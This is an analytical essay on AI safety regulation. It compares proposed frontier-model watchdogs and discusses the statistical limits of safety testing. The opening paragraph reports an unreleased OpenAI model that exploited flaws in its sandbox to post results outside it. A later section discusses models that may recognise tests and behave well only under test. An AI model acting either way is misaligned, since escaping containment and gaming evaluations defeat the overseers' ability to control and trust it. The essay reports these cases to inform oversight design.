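Companies do sometimes hold back a model. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction was to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing website that the model could not reach from its sandbox. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox, then posted the results. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not covered this kind of behaviour, and the company paused deployment while it built new safeguards. Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos. But each company was responding to a specific problem with one model, and neither paused development of new models until it understood them better.

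The better evidence that competition erodes safety is historical, and it comes from two critics of AI restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in these industries cut corners because other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and the companies stopped when regulation made them bear it. If AI companies are under the same pressure, a voluntary watchdog is a weak remedy, because a company that will not wait on its own can also decline to submit its model. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a precise plan for making them mandatory.

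It is doubtful how much time a watchdog could provide. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. That is long enough for defenders to repair software before attackers get the same tools, but far too short for interpretability research, where specialists took years to discover that they had misread their most famous neuron. To help close the gap, a watchdog would have to slow development itself or add to what people know.

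### Measuring a model and understanding it

The Standards Body would mainly measure dangerous abilities. A body meant to improve understanding would also study why models behave as they do. It could fund interpretability research, get researchers access to the internals of unpublished models, and compare incidents across companies. The Deep View (2026) quotes a suggestion that falls between these two roles, which is that the body publish predictions of how the next generation of models will score and let the public grade its accuracy. A good record would show that the testers could predict some of what new models will do, even if they could not explain it.

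Passing a test is compatible with very different explanations. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the point about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the logic is general. Let o be everything an observer can record and z the hidden property that the observer wants to know about. Any theory q of how the two are connected gives a joint distribution

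p_q(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

Summing over all values of z gives p(o) again, whatever q is. So unless something else restricts q, infinitely many theories fit the observations equally well, and we cannot choose between them by collecting more observations of the same kind.

Suppose a model refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test. It may be generally reluctant to help with such things, or it may have learned to recognise tests and refuse during them. Either would produce a perfect record, so another 10,000 requests would not show which is true. Testers would need a different kind of evidence, for example from the model's activations or from a situation it cannot distinguish from real use. The perfect record still shows how the model behaves under test conditions, which may be all a regulator needs if real conditions are similar enough.

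### The comparison with medicine

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. Regulators approve drugs because trials show that they are safe and effective enough. Knowing the mechanism helps but is not essential. If this standard is acceptable for medicines, it might be acceptable for AI.

Kaur (2026) recounts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators once treated the absence of observed harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, they began to require trials large enough to detect the harms in question, with the analysis planned in advance. Kaur argues that an AI test can support a claim about safety only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent real use, and good behaviour on the test carries over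 to situations outside it.

The number of prompts in a safety test limits how rare a harm it can reliably detect. If a model does harm in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it does none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1 in 174. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would produce more than 5,000 harmful answers daily. A model that does harm once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing the same test with no failures. For harms that occur once in 100,000 requests, testers would need almost 300,000 independent prompts to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%.

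Kaur still sees value in testing. Existing benchmarks are large enough to be informative about harms as common as 1 in 100, and skilled attackers learn far more per attempt than a fixed list of prompts does. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. But to know that a campaign is this good, testers must try it on a model they already know to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result of such a check. Without that result, it is hard to convert the thousands of hours that red-teamers spent on Fable 5 into a probability that its safeguards would hold.

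Representative samples are also hard to get. Kaur compared the prompts in two leading safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and safety benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attacks. Nobody outside the companies seems to have a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

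The biggest difference between AI models and drugs is that a model's behaviour is less stable. A pill has the same chemistry in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developer may soon change the model or the tools around it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Developers can also improve a test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of medical AI in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as judged by another AI model. The same prompt cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

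The remedy in that paper is to compare each new version with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that developers have never used, and to demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Applied to frontier models, this would mean requiring much stronger evidence to release open weights than to release a service that its maker can quickly withdraw. The medical comparison therefore supports approving models on test results when the harms are common and the release is reversible, but it gives little reassurance about harms that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once.

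### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole approach. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, because organisations must build products and change how they work before a new ability has much effect. Since benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, they think the speed of progress in the laboratory matters much less than Hassabis supposes. They also doubt that anyone can judge a model's dangers in isolation, because a model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing.

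In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour putting most defences outside the model, in email filters, better-protected software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They call this resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences or bans on open weights. They argue that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which fails if a model leaks, and that it concentrates the market in a few companies. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster its maker did not intend, as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, much as further measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth.

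That last point favours a body that does the research, and the two authors want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. In their 2026 essay, they also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow adoption. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admired their original essay but thought that AI's unpredictable abilities might justify extraordinary regulation. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June directive against Anthropic did all three, and a law requiring models to pass a test would do the first two. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

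At least one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions now looks doubtful. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they counted on this to make AI easier to control. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people often give to charity willingly, so the result does not show that AI can talk someone into doing something dangerous.

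The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing models that make such estimates of its limits irrelevant. METR's evidence from Anthropic makes that more plausible than it was in 2025, though a doubled pace of improvement does not yet amount to such a loop. Without settling this dispute, the two camps agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour and that independent auditors should examine frontier systems both during and at the end of training.

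### Learning from use, premature rules and delay

The joint essay also says that wider use helps people learn about AI's strengths and risks. OpenAI's sandbox incident supports this, because the company discovered the problem by running the model on long tasks. If understanding comes from use, holding models back could prolong the ignorance that is supposed to justify the delay. But OpenAI learned about the problem from a model it had not released. Developers can widen access in stages and stop when something goes wrong. Others can learn from failures only if someone reports them, and reporting took months after the Medicare breach.

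A related worry is that safety laws written now would target the wrong problems, as laws drafted at the start of the Industrial Revolution might have done. The legal review Jotwell describes this as an important lesson of the normal-technology view. Kapoor and Narayanan give a more recent example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

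Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter and making them mandatory only after they have proved "effective and robust". This would protect against outdated tests better than a statute with fixed thresholds. But he does not say what would count as proof, and a body with its own staff and budget has some interest in finding that its tests work. Requirements to report incidents or publish results carry less risk, because they remain useful even if today's theories of AI risk turn out to be mistaken.

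Delay also does harm by keeping useful tools from patients, researchers and people who defend computer networks, and it may help foreign competitors. Kaur shows how a regulator could weigh these harms openly. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A clean result must then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, and 92,097 when the rate is 1 in 10,000. Hassabis gives no comparable reasoning for his 30 days. A month's wait is easy to defend for a model that might help to make a biological weapon, but much harder for one that is only slightly better at office work.

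### Stopping instead of testing

Other critics think Hassabis asks for far too little. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects several of their responses. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complains that the Standards Body would find out whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". Soares adds that the expert disagreement Hassabis mentions is over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. Aaron Scher wants a long-term international treaty to halt the creation of superintelligence, and Connor Leahy wants superintelligence prohibited.

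Soares's complaint is a little unfair, since a model that failed a mandatory test could not go on sale in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown. But the company that built a failed model could keep using it internally. Eli Tyre asks whether a lab would escape oversight entirely if it never released its best model and used it only to build more powerful AI. As Hassabis describes the tests, it apparently would. This omission is serious because OpenAI's model broke out of its sandbox before release, and METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic was clear only when it counted unreleased models.

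The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a less absolute alternative, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Researchers would use the time to work on alignment. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year on the slower path. That figure is part of the scenario and is not evidence that a slowdown would be cheap.

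If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, a month of testing is far too little, and the gap argument supports a halt. At much lower odds, the downsides of stopping carry more weight. The gap doesn't show which estimate is right, because not understanding a system is a reason to doubt both. Research on understanding could continue during a halt, since much of the recent progress on neurons came from modest open-weight models that already exist. But it would be hard to know when to end the halt. Waiting "until understanding catches up" requires a measure of understanding, and nobody has one for models' internals. Some of the relevant problems, such as the loss of visible reasoning, also appear most clearly in the newest models, so researchers might not encounter the next such problem until development resumed.

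### How far the argument reaches

The premises justify giving someone outside the companies early access to frontier models, including models in internal use, and requiring them to report what they find. The case for also letting them block releases is good when testers can measure a dangerous ability and nobody could undo the release. It is weaker when a model's maker can withdraw it. The case for slowing all development depends on estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which require evidence beyond the gap between AI progress and human understanding.

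The argument also does not determine who should run the body. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, but they would give the job to different institutions. Putting the government in charge would not guarantee a useful check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that Trump's June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standards for identifying advanced models and decide which models meet them, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

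## Three designs for the body: self-regulator, federal agency, international forum

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading American labs each published a design for a watchdog. Hassabis wants a private body under federal supervision, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a government agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum led by the United States. Axios called these a FINRA, an FAA and an IAEA for AI.

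The labels are convenient but misleading. Hassabis's proposal would eventually require every frontier model to pass a test before sale, which is closer to how the FAA treats aircraft than to how FINRA treats brokers. Anthropic's detailed version of Amodei's plan would have an agency mostly supervise companies and penalise violations, as FINRA does. Altman cited the IAEA as only one of several models for his forum.

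### The self-regulator

FINRA is a private body, but membership works like a licence because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. An applicant must show that it has enough capital, qualified staff and a system for supervising them, and its brokers must pass exams. A firm that loses its membership can no longer do business with the public.

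FINRA writes rules for its members, but most of those rules need the SEC's approval to take effect. FINRA files a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. If the SEC uses every extension, the process can take 240 days. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners inspect member firms regularly, the riskiest most often, and can demand documents and testimony. When they find a violation, enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two other members, usually from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the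 decision, because a private body would then be using government power without supervision.

Hassabis's Standards Body would, like FINRA, be funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. He does not name the agency, and the body could be either a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a White House version that would sit under the SEC. Kahn adds that no other federal agency has a clear legal mandate to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, but this is an overstatement, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry. Congress did not write either agency's statute with AI developers in mind.

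A board would run the Standards Body. In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In his interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), alongside members from industry and government.

Coverage would depend on benchmark scores, not on a company's size or the cost of training. A startup that trained a frontier model cheaply would come under the rules as soon as the model passed the thresholds. Hassabis writes that the framework "could" also apply to foreign and open-weight models, which Axios reported as "would". The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because a rule about the American market does little to stop Americans from downloading a model published abroad.

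At first, labs would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release", though Kahn gives 30 days as the minimum, not the maximum. Trump's June order already lets labs voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days, so the first stage would change who does the testing more than what labs must do. The later requirement to pass the test would be a much larger change.

FINRA has no close equivalent of that test. It polices the firms that sell investments and does not test every share or bond before sale. By contrast, Hassabis's test of the product would become compulsory, but he would only "encourage" labs to follow rules of conduct, such as publishing technical details of their models, vetting key staff, protecting their networks and funding safety research. After release, labs would work with the Standards Body to fix critical vulnerabilities, but Hassabis does not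 give it the power to recall a model.

He also wants to update the tests about every quarter. That would be difficult if a federal agency had to approve each change, as the SEC does with FINRA's rules, because a test could be due for replacement before its review was finished. The agency could instead approve a general procedure and let the Standards Body choose the tests, but this would give the industry-funded body much more discretion over what counts as a pass.

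The power to slow development is the vaguest part of the plan. Hassabis writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary", without saying who would decide or whether a lab could refuse. He also hopes that other countries would build on the American framework, but he proposes no treaty or membership.

### Reception by the other labs

Competitors welcomed the plan. Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and the heads of Microsoft and its AI division endorsed it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios, and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. All three lab leaders already supported outside testing, and the agreement Clark described does not cover who should be able to stop a release.

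In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), also praised Hassabis's ideas, but he used most of the article to promote OpenAI's own plan, in which CAISI leads the testing.

Some people who dislike regulation preferred the plan to the alternatives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told his followers that it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn. He was much harsher about Amodei's agency, calling it "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. But a compulsory test run by a private body could cause the same delays, so Sacks's distinction makes more sense for the voluntary stage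 of Hassabis's plan than for the compulsory testing that would follow.

Companies outside the leading group were less supportive. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity had no scientific basis.

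#### The labs go ahead alone

By September the three labs were working together on a version of Hassabis's plan. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would help build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". The body's reported working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

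*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting by the Chinese financial journalist 李, says that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that the effort stalled after Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected in public. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

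According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the work, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide it. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if they developed a sufficiently capable model.

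Without a federal supervisor, SAFA would resemble FINRA much less than Hassabis's original proposal does. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires them to join, and brokers can appeal its decisions to the SEC and the courts. A lab that disliked a SAFA ruling could presumably leave, and a competitor that felt unfairly treated would have no regulator to appeal to. SAFA could still help settle how serious a jailbreak is, which nobody had done before the Fable 5 dispute, but it could not keep an unwilling company's model off the market.

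### The federal agency

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He previously favoured transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed the important ones. He now thinks the cyber abilities of Mythos show that governments should require testing and auditing of frontier models, and should "block or reverse" the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards.

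#### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. The two sides establish which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any new feature that existing rules do not cover. They then agree on how the company will show that it meets each rule, by engineering analysis, ground tests or test flights. The company does most of this work. FAA staff review the results, watch some of the tests and fly the aircraft themselves. A completely new design usually takes five to nine years to certify.

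The type certificate covers only the design. The maker also needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Significant changes to a design need further approval. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The agency had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. The case shows why a regulator needs power over products already in use, and how much it can come to depend on the company it regulates.

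Aircraft certification also relies on a kind of understanding that AI developers do not have. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. No company could fly enough test hours to demonstrate that directly. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts and show that one failure will not cause others. Nobody can yet analyze a neural network part by part in this way, so an FAA for AI would have to rely much more on tests of the finished model, despite their statistical limits.

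#### What Anthropic would put into law

Amodei published the essay with a more detailed legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, from Anthropic (2026). It leaves open whether the regulator would be a new agency or an existing one. Government staff could do the evaluations, as at the FAA, or the government could license private evaluators and inspect their work. Amodei calls the second option "regulatory markets".

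A developer would come under the rules if it trained models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds are easier to check than benchmark scores, but they could miss a small company with an efficient training method. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests adding a threshold based on capability over time.

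The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those risks worse. Developers would test for all four and publish a safety framework, a report on each significant new model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. The risk report would also cover models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than those on sale. This requirement partly answers Eli Tyre's objection that Hassabis's plan ignores unreleased models.

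Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and full risk report, then publish its own review, which would cover whether the developer had redacted too much. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how this might work. In September Amodei moved voluntarily towards this arrangement when he announced that outside evaluators would have permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

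The agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit this authority. They could make the agency go to court for every remedy, perhaps with temporary orders when a catastrophe seemed imminent. They could also require it to rely on the published assessments rather than its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from political favouritism, but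 the agency would be unable to act if both the developer and the evaluator missed something that its own experts could see.

Amodei wants the government to have the power to "block or deter" deployment, and Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience. Axios went further than either text when it described Amodei's agency as able to block a release "from Day 1". A more important difference from aviation is that, under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that had met its reporting and evaluation duties could release a model without a certificate unless the agency stepped in, whereas an aircraft cannot fly until the FAA approves it.

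Internationally, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share AI chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and he hopes all eventually would. He also warns that future models may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need much stricter rules.

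### The international forum

Altman set out his proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Altman said it could also govern the labs and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He pointed to international aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA.

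He had raised the idea two weeks earlier at a lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Lehane afterwards described it as a place for "different democratic countries" to work together. The IAEA is an odd comparison for a forum of democracies, since both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it from the start.

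The published descriptions leave the forum's legal form and voting rules unclear. In Axios's summary, the forum would certify countries and companies. Altman himself promises access to those who follow the rules, which resembles the IAEA's original bargain, under which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and accepted checks that they were not building weapons.

Access to technology is a good incentive for a country that wants frontier models, but a poor one for the companies that make them. If OpenAI broke the forum's rules, the forum could hardly punish it by withholding OpenAI's own models. It would need governments to close their markets to OpenAI or penalise it under national law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society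 help to write them.

#### OpenAI's plan for the United States

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a national law that would make CAISI a permanent institution with more money, faster hiring, access to secure government computers, and a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and how it had responded to them.

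CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that an overloaded office should not hold up useful products. But a government could then weaken the tests by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI would not start compulsory evaluations until CAISI was ready, but that would not protect the tests if a later government cut CAISI's budget.

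OpenAI's plan, unlike Anthropic's, would not let the government block a model. It does include some requirements that Hassabis's plan lacks. Large developers would need annual independent audits, and accredited assessors would periodically examine powerful models in internal use and measure progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would allow that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes.

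Altman has argued that elected representatives should make the rules. In an article quoted by Reece (2026), he says that the most important decisions should not belong to "a small number of companies in San Francisco". OpenAI's plan follows this principle for writing the rules, but it lets the company make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

#### The change since 2023

OpenAI's leaders once wanted a much stronger international body. In May 2023 they wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely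 a company deployed them. OpenAI's leaders also suggested that governments might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

Altman later named both the IAEA and ICANN as possible models in an interview with Axios (2024). ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, is the softer model because it keeps a technical system working and does not inspect anyone for dangerous behaviour. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that the world might need a body similar to the IAEA, with the ability to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

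The 2023 authority would have had direct power over labs, while the 2026 forum would mostly set standards and reward those who followed them. The weaker design may be more realistic, since no government had offered to create the stronger body. It also suits OpenAI better, because by 2026 the company had far more to lose from an inspector who could limit its releases.

OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. In his September article, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published later that month, proposed linking national and international standards and agreeing on common measurements and incident reports. But Lehane still presented the June plan as the basis for federal law, so OpenAI had not withdrawn its objection to letting CAISI block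 a model.

### A launch in two weeks

The table compares the three designs. In the last column, the forum is Altman's proposal and the domestic rules are OpenAI's.

| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal oversight | Government agency, possibly with licensed private evaluators | International forum; at home, a stronger CAISI |
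| Who decides | A board that includes independent experts | The agency, possibly only through a court | Forum: unclear. At home: the developer |
| What is covered | Models above benchmark thresholds, potentially including foreign and open-weight ones | Developers above thresholds for training compute and for revenue or research spending | Forum: advanced AI, with no published threshold. At home: the most capable models |
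| When rules bind | After a voluntary stage, once the tests have proved reliable | After enactment, with outside evaluation within six months | Forum: when countries and companies join. At home: when CAISI is ready |
| Power over a release | Eventually, no pass means no US launch | Fines, bans on further releases, limits on models in use | At home: recommendations and published findings |
| International part | A US framework that others may build on | A coalition of democracies with compatible rules | The forum, with access to technology as the reward |

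Suppose a lab has finished a model that could substantially help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The lab has added safeguards, but no outsider has tested them, and it wants to launch the model in 14 days.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a lab could submit a model immediately or not at all. If it submitted the model, the Standards Body would have two weeks to test it, unless the lab agreed to wait the full 30 days. The testers could warn the lab that its safeguards were inadequate, but they could not make it cancel the launch. Only the government could do that, perhaps with export controls like those it used against Anthropic.

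Once the test became compulsory, the lab could not launch in the United States without a pass. A 30-day test would delay the launch by 16 days, and a failure would delay it until the lab had fixed the problem. The Standards Body could block the launch without first winning a court case, which is the strongest power over a release in any of the three designs. Hassabis sets no deadline for the compulsory test and mentions no right of appeal. In the meantime, the lab could launch abroad or keep using the model internally.

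Under Anthropic's framework, the lab would have to test the model for biological risks and publish the results at launch. If the lab or its evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards, the agency could seek a ban or restrictions. Whether it could act within 14 days would depend on choices that Anthropic leaves to lawmakers. An agency with direct authority might issue an order in days, while one that had to sue would probably need a temporary court order.

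The wording is also ambiguous. Anthropic defines the last violation in terms of models "as deployed", so a company might argue that the agency cannot act before launch. Amodei clearly wants the government to be able to block a release, and a statute would need to grant that power explicitly. If the evaluator had not yet examined the new model, the agency might have no published finding to act on, though it could argue that the developer had failed to complete a required evaluation.

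Under OpenAI's domestic plan, CAISI would evaluate the model before launch. If the legal deadline were 30 days, the lab would have to wait for the results or for the deadline to pass. CAISI might conclude that the safeguards were easy to defeat and recommend a delay. The lab could then publish that conclusion, explain why it disagreed, and launch anyway. It would risk lawsuits and public anger, and the government might act under another law. Altman's forum could later find that the lab had broken the forum's standards, but he has not described a procedure for stopping a launch in progress.

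The differences would matter most if the lab planned to release the model's weights. An agency that acted on day 15 could still make a company shut down a service on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after launch, but anyone might already have copied an open-weight model. Hassabis's compulsory test would at least make it illegal to publish the weights in the United States until the model had passed. Anthropic's proposed agency would have to get an order before day 14, and CAISI could only advise the lab to keep the weights private.

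## How models would be tested before release

Hassabis describes the testing in only a few paragraphs, but they are enough to reconstruct the procedure, from choosing which models to test to fixing faults found after release. CAISI and AISI already do some of this work, but neither has a public rule for using test results to make release decisions.

### Choosing the models

The US government already uses a secret threshold to choose models for testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Trump's June order has national security agencies build classified benchmarks of hacking ability. Models above the threshold fall under the order's 30-day access scheme. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House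 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a startup could not look up how close its model was to the threshold. AISI has chosen models less formally, concentrating in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time.

The Standards Body would need a threshold that covered more than hacking and that developers could apply to their own models. It would also need to set how much computing power a model may use during the test. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes an agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. A model could therefore be exempt under a low limit but count as frontier-class under a higher one. Testing institutes are beginning to agree on such matters. A ten-member international network of them, which includes Britain and the United States,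 completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Hassabis wants the thresholds to rise with AI's capabilities. Older models would then fall below them while remaining as dangerous as before, a problem he does not discuss. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rising threshold might exempt such a model even though a closed model with the same abilities had to be tested half a year earlier. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would cover more models every year, eventually including some from the startups and universities that Hassabis wants to leave alone.

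### Getting access

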